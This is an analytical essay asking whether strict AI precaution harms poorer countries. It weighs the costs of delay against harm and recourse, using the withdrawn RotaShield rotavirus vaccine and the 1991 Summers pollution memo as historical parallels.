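# Is strict AI precaution a luxury that poorer countries cannot afford?

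## The argument that poorer countries cannot afford to wait

Strict precaution about artificial intelligence (AI) means withholding an AI system, or tightly limiting its use, until its makers or backers show that it is safe. Some officials, economists and commentators argue that this policy suits rich countries and harms poorer ones, because people with no doctor within reach lose more by waiting for a medical tool than people who can see a doctor. Critics reply that poorer countries would carry risks that companies create elsewhere, and that their citizens have little redress when something goes wrong. Poorer countries here are those the World Bank classes as low- and middle-income. They are home to 6.8 billion people, or 83% of humanity, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026).

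Health officials argued over much the same question after an American manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine in 1999, and governments in Asia and Africa have argued over it for decades with genetically modified crops. AI differs mainly in how fast it spreads. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. A government may therefore be deciding about a technology that many of its citizens already have on their phones.

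### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Poorer countries have far fewer skilled people, such as doctors and teachers, for their populations than rich countries have.
2. AI tools can supply some of the missing skill.
3. For many people in poorer countries, the alternative to the tool is no service at all, or a bad one.
4. Each year of delay therefore costs more in a poorer country than in a rich one.

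Its supporters conclude that a poorer country should accept an AI tool sooner, and on thinner proof of safety, than a rich country would.

Nobody seriously disputes that poorer countries are short of doctors and teachers. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In *AI can be a great leveller for the Global South*, Anir Chowdhury, a policy adviser to the government of Bangladesh, puts his country's figure at 0.5 per 1,000 and recalls that it entered the Covid-19 pandemic with only one laboratory able to run the standard PCR test. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that the world would need 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030, about 15 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. That estimate includes replacements for teachers who leave the profession, so it overstates the current shortage.

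It is less certain that AI can fill such gaps. The World Bank's economists put most of their hope in what they call small AI, low-cost tools that work on basic devices and weak connections, such as a text-message tutor or a model that runs offline on a phone. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gives the examples of a nurse getting help reading a medical scan and a farmer getting advice on when to plant. Trials in Kenyan clinics and Ghanaian schools have begun to measure how well this works, but most of the field has no such trials. The World Bank team found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured an effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care, and concluded that few AI health interventions had been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. There are also people most tools cannot reach. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan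 Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's announcement of the report (2026).

The argument depends most on its third premise, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an AI tool catches 70 of every 100 serious illnesses in the people who consult it, a good doctor catches 90, and a village drug shopkeeper catches 30. Replacing the doctor with the tool would leave 20 more illnesses undiagnosed, while replacing the shopkeeper would leave 40 fewer. A regulator who considers only the tool's accuracy, and not the care its users would otherwise have had, will therefore make the wrong decision in one of these two situations. The average number of doctors per person doesn't show what that care would have been. A country with a low average can still have a capital full of clinics, and a tool that spreads first among people with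 smartphones may first reach people who already have a doctor.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because they leave out harm. Scarcity raises the benefit of a tool, but how much a country loses by waiting also depends on the harm the tool does. If countries that are short of doctors are also short of inspectors, judges and statisticians, harm may be larger or last longer in the same places where the benefit is larger.

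The Bank's figures on work also support the argument less than its tone suggests. Generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones, so poorer countries have less to fear from automation. But it could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, compared with 18.7% in rich ones, and the Bank's economists expect a much smaller effect on productivity in developing economies if exposure and adoption stay as they are. A rich country may therefore lose more economic output from a year's delay at present. The claim that a poorer country loses more has to rest on what people get from a clinic or a school, and on how much worse their alternative is.

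### Who makes the argument

Gill holds the most prominent position of anyone who has made this argument. In his August 2026 foreword to the report, he wrote that AI was a lifeline for developing economies, that "the costs of defensiveness or passivity are simply too high", and that these countries should let richer ones worry about whether AI might eventually wipe out the human race. To support this, he points out that Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. In allAfrica's *In the Hands of Innovators From the Global South, AI Can Transform*, Amandeep Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, similarly says that countries that missed steam power ended up 50 years behind.

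The history supports this argument less than it seems to. India was under British rule for much of the age of steam, and it did not miss out because its regulators were too careful. The comparison is a reason to acquire new machinery, which is different from relaxing the rules on it. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) gives a similar history but emphasizes that AI may again widen the gap between countries unless governments act deliberately to spread its benefits.

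A second group of writers focuses on attitudes to AI and calls pessimism a luxury. In *Fear is a privilege* (Abdelsattar, 2025), Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, says "It's a luxury to be pessimistic", since people in the West worry about what they might lose while people in the Global South (a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) look to what they might gain. She thinks policy that starts from fear kills experimentation. She had already made the scholarly version of this case in *The privilege of pessimism* (2025), which describes a Western "pessimism paralysis" and a moral duty to hope. A column in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, similarly argued that countries with pressing needs in health, farming and schooling cannot wait for perfect rules or risk-free deployments, according to Smith's AI-generated summary,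 *AI Pessimism is a Luxury the Global South Cannot Afford*. However, few advocates of precaution ask for perfect rules or deployments free of risk.

Arora's position is more careful than the slogan. She calls for "rational optimism", wants platforms to penalize users who spread misogyny and hate speech, and points out that women who stay offline because of deepfake pornography are responding sensibly to a real danger. But a health ministry cannot use a general argument for hope to decide whether to license a particular tool.

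It is also unclear whether people in poorer countries are as hopeful as these writers believe. James Manyika of Google told an audience in September 2026 that the Global South is more optimistic about AI than the United States (Capelouto, 2026), but Google sells AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, cites a 2021 poll by the Lloyd's Register Foundation in which distrust of AI was highest among people in lower-income countries. That poll predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since. Arora's evidence comes largely from young people already online, who are the most likely to be enthusiastic. Even if people in poorer countries are optimistic about AI, their optimism is poor evidence that the technology is safe.

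### What precaution can mean

The idea of precaution comes from environmental law, where it has a weak and a strong form. The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does not specify who has to prove what, and it allows governments to consider cost. States are to apply precaution "according to their capabilities", so the original text already allowed that a poor country might do less than a rich one.

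The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, sets out a stronger principle than the Rio Declaration's. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Strict precaution about AI is a principle of this kind. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions give no guidance, because withholding something has dangers too. If a drug is kept off the market, for example, the people it would have cured stay ill. The case against precaution in poorer countries adds to Sunstein's objection the claim that the dangers of withholding grow as income falls. It does not apply to the weaker principle, since a government that follows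 the Rio Declaration may weigh those dangers along with the rest.

"AI precaution" is itself an ambiguous phrase, and much of the disagreement comes from people using it for three different policies.

**Limits on local use.** A health ministry might keep a diagnostic chatbot out of public clinics until a trial shows that patients do better with it. Any harm from the delay falls on the country's own citizens, as does the protection, and the ministry can lift the limit at any time. The four premises apply most directly to limits of this kind.

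**Strict national AI laws** require developers to test, register or license their systems before anyone in the country may use them. They apply to AI used for farming advice as well as in hospitals. If the state cannot enforce them, they may hold back the local firms that obey while foreign apps carry on as before. But a lack of rules can also delay adoption. The Bank's economists list legal and ethical worries, and the lack of frameworks for dealing with them, among the main barriers to adopting AI.

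**Slowing frontier AI** means that companies or governments hold back the development of the most capable general-purpose models. This proposal is at the centre of the 2026 slowdown debate. Most poorer countries can neither impose such a slowdown nor end it, because a few companies in a few economies control these models and the chips they run on. A pause in training new models would leave existing ones in use, but it would delay later gains, such as cheaper models or models that handle more African languages. It might also lower the risk of a disaster that would spread across borders.

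Someone can consistently want quick approval for a tutoring service in Accra and slower development of frontier models in California. Gill conflates the two issues in his remark about leaving AI doom to the rich world. His evidence about weather forecasts and eye screening concerns local use and has little bearing on how fast anyone should build the next frontier model.

Judged against these three policies, the World Bank's overall position is milder than its chief economist's foreword. Its economists clearly oppose strict precaution in national law. They say governments should begin with voluntary industry standards, then apply existing laws where markets fail to protect people, and work with other countries on rules that avoid unnecessary barriers. They add in the chapter on regulation that market forces alone may not be enough, and that rules have no practical effect if governments cannot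 enforce them. They are more cautious about local use. Gill himself reports that a medical AI trained on data from wealthy countries recommended more laboratory tests in Nigeria than local conditions warranted. For public services, the Bank recommends predictive AI in back-office work over generative AI at the front line, and it wants governments to test and evaluate tools before expanding them. That advice is a form of weak precaution, and it is hard to reconcile with the demand for haste, since a good evaluation takes time and poor governments have few people to run one.

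Governments also have financial reasons to be selective. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves these countries little room for expensive industrial policy on AI. Their realistic opportunity, Grigorian argues, is to adopt AI by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it.

### Risk from elsewhere and little recourse

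One of the critics' two main objections concerns externalized risk, which is risk that falls on people other than those who create or profit from it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that companies are building highly capable AI mainly in the Global North, but its effects will fall disproportionately on Global South countries with long-standing vulnerabilities such as weak state institutions. If they are right, a poorer country gains nothing by ignoring the largest risks, because it will bear them whether or not it uses the systems. Poorer countries also have little say in international AI governance initiatives outside the UN, where the World Bank team found developing countries systematically underrepresented. A commentator in Rwanda argues for taking part in a New Times article, *The Global South can't afford to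 sit out the AI debate*, whose title reverses Gill's language of affordability.

This objection has force against a policy of not slowing frontier AI development at all, but much less against using an AI tool in a clinic, where the patients who bear the risk also get the benefit.

The other objection concerns recourse, the practical means for a harmed person to have a decision reversed, be compensated or hold someone to account. Global Voices' *Does AI really have the power to positively transform the lives* (2025) describes critics of Western-centric AI tools as having "few pathways for recourse" and far smaller resources than the companies they criticise. Muhammad Faizan Fakhar (2026), a researcher at a security institute in Islamabad, warned in the South China Morning Post that countries without their own research and oversight could become "testing grounds" for new technologies. He wrote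 that AI strategies in the Global South often set ambitious goals without binding rules, budgets or anyone in charge of enforcement. Fakhar does not oppose AI, and he thinks poorer countries cannot risk a backlash against it like the one in the West, but he objects to adoption running ahead of oversight.

Weak recourse does count against local use, and supporters of the argument will find it harder to answer because it results from the same scarcity they cite. The World Bank team reports that regulators in low-income countries name inadequate budgets as an obstacle much more often than regulators in rich ones. Civil-society groups from the Global South have pressed the point themselves, so caution about AI is evidently not confined to rich countries. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance ask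 the UN for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights.

### What a year's delay costs

The cost of delay is the benefit, net of harm, that people would have had if a government had allowed a technology earlier. For one year it comes to

N × (b − h)

where N is the number of people who would have used the technology, b is the average benefit to each of them over the alternative they really have, and h is the average harm to each. When h is larger than b the cost is negative, and the delay has done good.

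Nobody knows b and h beforehand, so a government has to work with probabilities. For example, a hypothetical tool with one million users might have an 80% chance of being sound and helping 5,000 people a year, and a 20% chance of being faulty and harming 10,000 people a year. The expected benefit of a year's use is then 0.8 × 5,000, or 4,000 people helped, and the expected harm is 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000 people harmed. Dividing by the million users gives a b of 0.004 and an h of 0.002. Counting one person helped the same as one person harmed is crude, because no number of better marks in arithmetic offsets a death, but on that assumption a year's delay forgoes an expected net benefit to 2,000 people.

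A faulty tool does harm until somebody notices and stops it, but that sum counts exactly one year of harm. Suppose instead that the government can either launch the tool now or wait a year for a trial that will settle whether it is sound. If the tool is sound, launching now gains one extra year of help, which is worth 4,000 people on average. If it is faulty, launching now does harm until somebody corrects the fault, at an average of 2,000 people a year.

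| How long a faulty tool does harm | Expected help | Expected harm | Net result of launching now | Chance of a fault at which launching stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4,000 | 500 | gain of 3,500 | 67% |
| 1 year | 4,000 | 2,000 | gain of 2,000 | 33% |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 4,000 | nil | 20% |
| 10 years | 4,000 | 20,000 | loss of 16,000 | 5% |

The tool and the odds are the same in every row. A country that can withdraw a bad product within three months does well to launch even if the product is probably faulty, while a country that will need ten years should want to be about 95% sure that the product is sound. The argument against waiting starts from a shortage of skilled people, but that shortage also weakens it. In the World Bank's survey of government bodies, more than half of the agencies in low- and lower-middle-income economies had no mechanism for evaluating how their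 AI performs. A shortage of doctors raises b, but a shortage of evaluators makes the harm last longer, and which effect is larger will differ from one tool to the next.

The example also gives the other side an argument, because it assumes that a trial will find the answer during the year of waiting. If the government waits and nobody runs the trial, it will face the same gamble a year later and will have given up the 4,000 for nothing.

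To account for the critics' objections, let s be the share of the harm that falls on outsiders, and r the share that someone compensates for. The harm left with the victims is (1 − r) × h, but a decision-maker who cares only about insiders counts only (1 − s) × (1 − r) × h. In the ten-year case, if 90% of the harm falls on outsiders and nobody compensates for any of it, the decision-maker counts an expected harm of 2,000 instead of 20,000. Launching then looks like a net gain of 2,000 people, although it is a net loss of 16,000 when everyone is counted.

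Recourse has the opposite effect. If courts or officials remedy half of the harm, the loss in the ten-year case shrinks from 16,000 to 6,000, and launching breaks even once they remedy 80%. These figures somewhat overstate what compensation achieves. An official who restores a wrongly cancelled benefit undoes much of the harm, but a cash payment only moves the cost from the victim to whoever pays, and neither helps someone who has died. But if the maker has to pay, it will count harm to outsiders when deciding whether to launch, and it has a reason to find the fault in three months rather than pay for ten years of damage.

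## RotaShield, a vaccine withdrawn for American children

RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, is a rare case in which researchers have measured most of the quantities in that calculation. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every child by the age of five, but a child who gets fluids in time seldom dies of it. Before the vaccine, about 3.5 million American children fell ill each year, 55,000 were hospitalised and 20 to 40 died, according to the National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*. Worldwide, the virus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 children a year, most of them in poorer countries, according to Braine's *Rotavirus vaccine introduction in Mexico sets precedent*.

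### Licensing and withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed RotaShield, a vaccine made by the drug company Wyeth, on 31 August 1998. Infants were to swallow a dose at two, four and six months. In three trials, it had been 80 to 100% effective against severe rotavirus disease. Across all the trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it, compared with one of 4,633 infants on a placebo. A difference that small could easily have arisen by chance, so the FDA approved the vaccine, and the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect.

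About 600,000 American children received RotaShield in its first nine months, according to *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021). By July 1999 the national system for reporting side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised parents and doctors to postpone vaccination, and Wyeth stopped distributing the product. In October Wyeth withdrew the vaccine, and the CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation. The CDC cautioned in its notice, *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*, that the decision "may not be applicable to other settings" with far more rotavirus disease.

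A national study then compared infants who had suffered an obstruction with similar infants who had not. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that the odds of an obstruction were about 22 times higher than normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. Because the condition is rare, the absolute risk was still small. Early estimates ranged from one extra case per 4,670 infants to one per 9,474. Researchers later settled on about 1 in 10,000, though some reassessments were as low as 1 in 32,000. One vaccinated child died and a few dozen needed surgery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*.

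American children may not have been better off without the vaccine. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later re-examined the decision using data available in 1999. It assumed that three-quarters of infants would get the vaccine and that 1.3% of obstructions would be fatal. It estimated 15 deaths a year with RotaShield on the market, about ten from rotavirus and five from the vaccine, compared with 30 without it. It also estimated about 18,000 hospital cases with the vaccine and 55,000 without.

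That count only partly explains the withdrawal. For *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk*, Schwartz (2012) read the transcripts of the advisory meetings and interviewed six former CDC officials and committee members. He concluded that concern for public confidence in vaccination as a whole had significantly shaped the decision, which came during several unrelated vaccine controversies. That concern is defensible, because RotaShield's net gain in the United States was only about 15 lives a year, and a modest fall in the use of other childhood vaccines could have cancelled it.

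It is harder to say whether confidence was really at risk. According to *Rotavirus vaccine and the news media, 1987-2001*, press coverage turned negative in July 1999 and calls about rotavirus to a hotline rose, but calls on other topics did not. Either the alarm would not have spread to other vaccines anyway, or the quick suspension contained it.

### The balance for a million infants

The same calculation gives a very different answer in poorer countries. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* (Patel, Clark and colleagues, 2012) used an estimate of 453,000 rotavirus deaths in 2008, nearly all of them in 158 low- and middle-income countries with 123.6 million births a year. That is about 3,665 deaths per million births, compared with 7.5 per million for thirty deaths among four million American births.

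The table below shows what would happen if a million infants in each setting received RotaShield and it obstructed the bowel of 1 in 10,000. The assumed efficacy in the United States is 90%, the National Academies' middle estimate. In poorer countries it is 50%, the bottom of the range that Glass and colleagues give for RotaShield's first two successors in African and Asian trials. In the middle column, a quarter of obstructions are fatal, as Patel and colleagues assume for Africa and Asia. That is about double the rate that one large African study found. In the last column, no child can get surgery and every obstruction is fatal.

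| Per million infants vaccinated | United States | Poorer countries | Poorer countries, every obstruction fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without a vaccine | 7.5 | 3,665 | 3,665 |
| Deaths the vaccine prevents | 6.8 | 1,833 | 1,833 |
| Obstructions the vaccine causes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths the vaccine causes | 1.3 | 25 | 100 |
| Deaths prevented for each death caused | 5 | 73 | 18 |

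By the delay formula, using the middle column, a year without the vaccine results in about 330 times as many lives lost per infant in the poorer countries as in the United States. If American hospitals could not treat bowel obstructions, RotaShield would kill 100 infants per million there and save seven. In the poorer countries, the lack of surgeons quadruples the deaths from the vaccine, but it still saves far more infants than it kills. Even if every obstruction were fatal, the vaccine's deaths would cancel out the lives it saved there only if it caused an obstruction in about one infant in 550, which is 18 times the estimated risk.

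The risk might well have been higher than 1 in 10,000 in a poor country. Clark, Tate and colleagues (2019) point out in *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination* that most of the American excess came from older infants in a catch-up campaign. Many babies in poorer countries reach a clinic late, and natural intussusception is more common in parts of Asia. But even if these factors together raised the risk tenfold and every case were fatal, the vaccine would prevent about 1,800 deaths per million infants and cause 1,000.

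The efficacy figure is the less certain part of the estimate, because several earlier oral vaccines, including those against polio and cholera, had worked less well in poor countries. In 1999 a careful health ministry would have wanted a local trial before giving RotaShield to every infant. The table strongly supports running such trials at once.

### Why poorer countries did not get it

The CDC advised other countries to keep studying RotaShield, but the trials never took place because Wyeth stopped making the vaccine, as Braine reported. Wyeth had charged $38 a dose in the United States. With that market gone, its remaining customers would have been governments that could pay very little.

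Many public health experts supported further studies of RotaShield in developing countries, but some of those countries were reluctant to test a vaccine that had been withdrawn from the American market, according to Yen and colleagues. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2004 that health officials in Africa and Asia feared the political consequences if their countries looked like a dumping ground for a vaccine that a rich country had discarded. George Armah, a Ghanaian doctor, told the paper that "a vaccine was developed for a market that didn't need it".

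An official who refused the vaccine for fear of blame was not necessarily being foolish, though that fear did nothing to reduce the number of children dying. If a vaccinated child died of an obstruction, the parents would know the cause and newspapers could name the minister who had accepted a vaccine withdrawn in America, whereas parents whose child was saved by the vaccine would never know it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge a death from an intervention more harshly than a death from a failure to intervene, but add that ethicists after RotaShield held the two equally culpable.

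The American decision therefore had large effects on people who had no part in it, which Schwartz calls "foreseen but unintended consequences". Critics of AI worry about risks imposed on outsiders, but with RotaShield a rich country's caution harmed them. The United States gained some protection for its vaccination programme, while most of the harm from delay occurred in other countries.

A small Minnesota company, Biovirx, later acquired the licence and tried to revive the vaccine, arguing that the danger disappeared if infants had their first dose within three months of birth. According to the World Health Organization's *Safety of rotavirus vaccines* (2009), the organization's vaccine safety committee considered in December 2005 a similar claim about infants under 60 days old. Too few American infants had received the vaccine that young to test the claim, and the committee thought many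 countries would find a strict early schedule extremely hard to keep. By then a rival vaccine was on sale in Mexico.

### Imperialism or double standards

Charles Weijer, a Canadian bioethicist, argued in the BMJ in 2000 that it was imperialistic to export the American standard of safety to countries where rotavirus was a common cause of death. If a vaccine would save many lives in one population and very few in another, a single rule for both imposes the second population's priorities on the first. *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine*, a reply in the same journal, agreed that nobody should dismiss the vaccine prematurely for low-income settings, but called for its costs to be counted too, including the cost of treating side effects.

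Bhan and Green (2011) took up Weijer's argument a decade later in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*. They thought the withdrawal was prudent for the United States, but a moral error once it affected countries where, they wrote, the burden of disease was about 10,000 times greater. That figure compares total deaths. The gap per infant was nearer 500-fold, which is still large enough to support the argument.

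Others feared double standards, which had recently caused a dispute over HIV trials. In the 1990s researchers ran trials in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean of new ways to stop pregnant women passing HIV to their babies. The US government funded most of the trials. Some women received a placebo, although doctors in rich countries already had a drug that worked. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, attacked the trials in 1997. They warned that without a single international standard, sponsors could use the terrible state of health care in poor countries to justify "studies that could never pass ethical muster in the sponsoring country". *Unethical Clinical Trials Still Being Conducted in Developing Countries* (Carome, 2014) retells the dispute.

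Harold Varmus and David Satcher, then the heads of the National Institutes of Health and the CDC, defended the trials. They argued that the proven treatment was too expensive and complicated for the host countries, and that those countries needed to know whether a short, cheap course was better than no treatment, which was what most women were getting.

This defence and Weijer's argument both assume that one should judge a treatment against what people would otherwise have, which is also the third premise of the case against AI precaution. This premise is much easier to abuse when whoever invokes it could change the alternative. The sponsors of the HIV trials could have bought the proven drug for the women they enrolled, so the lack of treatment was partly their own choice. In 2000 nobody could have given a Ghanaian infant a safer rotavirus vaccine, because no company had one to sell. A government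 that accepted RotaShield would have applied the same test as a rich country, whether the expected good exceeded the harm, and reached a different answer because its children faced a different danger.

Lurie and Wolfe's warning still partly applies here. If bad hospitals make a riskier product acceptable, a manufacturer has less reason to improve the product and a donor has less reason to improve the hospitals. One safeguard is a principle Bhan and Green borrow from public health ethics, which allows a programme to do some harm only if there is no less harmful way to reach the same end. RotaShield could have passed that test in 2000, but would have failed it once poor countries could afford safer vaccines.

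The dispute returned when the Indian company Bharat Biotech tested its own cheap rotavirus vaccine in 2011 and 2012. About a third of the 6,800 infants received a placebo, although two proven vaccines existed by then. Carome condemned the trial as a persistent double standard. His objection is stronger than any objection to a RotaShield trial in 2000 would have been, because the organisers could have offered a proven vaccine instead of a placebo. But India's public programme supplied neither vaccine at the time, and the trial led to a vaccine that sells for about a dollar a dose or less.

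### The successors and their age limits

When Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, GlaxoSmithKline and Merck were already working on rival vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq. The FDA now required safety trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, and each company enrolled more than 60,000 infants. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, about one extra obstruction would be expected among the 10,054 infants vaccinated in RotaShield's trials, too few to distinguish from chance. Among 30,000 vaccinated infants, three would be expected, clustered in the weeks after a dose. Neither new vaccine showed an increase in obstructions.

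GlaxoSmithKline first sought approval for Rotarix in Mexico and launched it there in January 2005, before Europe had approved it and before the company had applied in the United States. RotaTeq reached American children in 2006. WHO wanted evidence from Africa and Asia before recommending the vaccines everywhere, and did not make that recommendation until 2009, ten years after RotaShield's withdrawal.

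Wider use then revealed a risk of bowel obstruction too small for the trials to detect. Bhan and Green cite studies that put the risk at one obstruction per 51,000 vaccinated infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil. Yen and colleagues collected figures that add up to about 1,300 deaths prevented and five caused for a single year's births in the two countries. Two later African studies found no significant increase in risk. Regulators kept the vaccines on the market.

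WHO had also tried to limit the danger by restricting the age of vaccination. Natural intussusception becomes about ten times more common between three and six months of age, so in 2009 WHO advised that no infant should start the vaccine at 15 weeks or older, or have a dose after 32 weeks. The rule excluded few children in the United States, where 93% of infants have their first routine injections by 15 weeks. In poorer countries, it excluded more than a fifth of the children clinics could otherwise have reached.

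Patel and colleagues modelled what would happen if those countries dropped the limits. They estimated that vaccination with the limits would prevent 155,800 rotavirus deaths a year and cause 253 deaths from obstruction. Without the limits, it would prevent 203,000 and cause 547. Dropping them would save 47,200 more children and kill 294 more. The median ratio across repeated simulations was 154 children saved for each one killed. The ratio was still above 20 to 1 when they assumed low efficacy, a higher risk of obstruction and a higher death rate from it. In April 2012 WHO's expert group on immunization reviewed this evidence and stopped recommending that every country keep the limits. It supported removing them wherever the lives saved outweighed the risk, and left the decision to each country.

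Clark and colleagues repeated the exercise for 135 countries after estimates of rotavirus deaths had fallen by more than half. A three-dose programme without age limits would prevent about 74,000 deaths and cause 201. Removing the limits accounted for about 12,000 of the deaths prevented and 79 of those caused, or 148 prevented for each one caused. But in 14 countries, including Argentina, Libya and Vietnam, late vaccination would prevent fewer than 50 deaths for each one it caused, mostly because few children there die of rotavirus. All 14 are in the World Bank's low- and middle-income groups, so a country's income was an unreliable guide to how much risk it should accept. Its death rate from the disease and its children's access to a hospital would be better guides.

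### What the larger trials gained and what the wait cost

The new vaccines were about five times safer than RotaShield, if we compare the Mexican figure with the 1 in 10,000. Giving a million infants Rotarix instead of RotaShield would therefore avoid about 80 obstructions. In a poor country, that means 20 fewer deaths if a quarter of obstructions are fatal, and 80 fewer if all of them are. Among a million infants who get no vaccine, about 1,800 die whom RotaShield could have saved. At those rates, a country that waited one year for the safer product would have to use it for between 20 and 90 years to make up for the deaths from waiting.

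The trials account for only part of the improvement. They showed that the new vaccines did not carry a risk as large as RotaShield's. They did not make the vaccines safer, but they probably made them easier to accept. Merck's head of biologics research told the Los Angeles Times that FDA approval would speed acceptance elsewhere, and ministries that had refused RotaShield later adopted its successors.

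Bhan and Green write that the failure to test and deploy RotaShield in developing countries "may have cost millions of lives". That is too high unless nearly everything had gone right. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 155,800 preventable deaths a year comes to about 1.6 million over the ten years to WHO's global recommendation. That total requires every poorer country to have begun vaccinating in 1999 and to have reached as many children as it does with its routine injections. No low-income country had a national rotavirus programme by July 2011, two years after the recommendation, and price was a large part of the reason. If RotaShield had brought vaccination forward by five years and reached a quarter as many children as the model assumes, it would have saved about 195,000 lives. Nobody can say which estimate is closer, because the answer depends on who would have paid for the vaccine.

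Supply remained unreliable even after the safety question was settled. In 2018 Merck told Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, that it would stop supplying RotaTeq to Burkina Faso, Ivory Coast, Mali and São Tomé and Príncipe (Reints, 2018, *Merck to Stop Selling Vaccine for Deadly Rotavirus in West Africa*). The price there had been about $3.50 a dose. That year WHO cleared two Indian vaccines for purchase by UN agencies. According to Glass and colleagues, RotaShield's disappearance had encouraged manufacturers in emerging economies to develop their own vaccines, and by 2020 more than 100 countries were vaccinating against rotavirus.

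## The 1991 World Bank memo and the price of risk

RotaShield was a better bet for poorer countries because it would have saved more children there. That argument counts every child's death equally. Economists can also reach the conclusion that poorer countries should accept more risk, by putting a lower money value on the lives at stake. The most notorious statement of this second argument is a 1991 World Bank memo from the office that Indermit Gill now holds.

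### The memo on dirty industries

Lawrence Summers was the World Bank's chief economist when he signed *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (1991). It opens by asking whether the Bank should encourage "MORE migration of the dirty industries" to less developed countries, and gives three reasons for doing so.

1. The cost of pollution that damages health depends on the earnings people lose through illness and early death. Wages are lowest in the poorest countries, so a given amount of pollution costs least there. The memo describes the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country as "impeccable".
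2. The first units of pollution probably do little damage and later ones do more. Thinly populated African countries are therefore "UNDER-polluted" compared with Los Angeles or Mexico City, and it is a pity that nobody can ship them the fumes from cars and power stations.
3. People care more about a clean environment as they get richer. A pollutant that changes the odds of prostate cancer by one in a million will worry people more where men live long enough to get the disease than where 200 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five.

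The memo ends with a warning that the usual objections, such as moral reasons, intrinsic rights and a lack of adequate markets, would work about as well against every Bank proposal for liberalization.

Someone leaked the memo within weeks. The Economist printed part of it on 8 February 1992 under the headline "Let Them Eat Pollution", which Foster (1993) took as his title. José Lutzenberger, Brazil's environment secretary, wrote to Summers that his reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane". Lutzenberger lost his job soon afterwards, according to *Larry Summers' War Against the Earth* (Vallette, 1999), a hostile account of Summers's career. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste, agreed to ban exports of this waste from the rich countries of the OECD to countries outside it.

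Lant Pritchett, an economist who worked for Summers, says he wrote the memo. In Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), he says he was criticizing a draft Bank report that claimed free trade would bring environmental benefits to developing countries. His seven pages of comments included an "ironic aside" suggesting that the Bank ought to endorse dumping pollutants on poor countries if doing so raised the world's welfare. By his account, Summers skimmed the comments and forwarded them under his own name, and somebody later cut them to one page without the context. Pritchett calls that version a "deliberate fraud and forgery".

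Summers gave the US Senate a slightly different explanation in 1993, saying that the memo used inflammatory language to clarify the strict economic logic and that nobody had meant it as a serious recommendation. The Nation's *Larry Summers's Ghosts* doubts that he would have taken the blame for a forgery for 15 years. He had never publicly denied writing the memo when Harvard appointed him president in 2001, according to The Harvard Crimson's *PSLM Recycles Controversial 1991 Summers Memo*.

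The answer matters more for Summers's reputation than for the argument, which other economists have since defended in earnest. Johnson, in *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, calls the premise valid and asks whether a person close to starving would take a better-paid job that brought more pollution. Many people understandably would. But that worker gets the higher wage, while a family living beside a waste dump may get nothing.

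### Two reasons that look alike

Hausman and McPherson, a philosopher of economics and an economist, use the memo in *Ethics in Welfare Economics* (2006) to show the moral assumptions behind mainstream economic advice. One is that a dollar's worth of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. On that assumption, a risk can look more acceptable in a poor country either because people there gain more from taking it or because the calculation puts a lower price on their lives.

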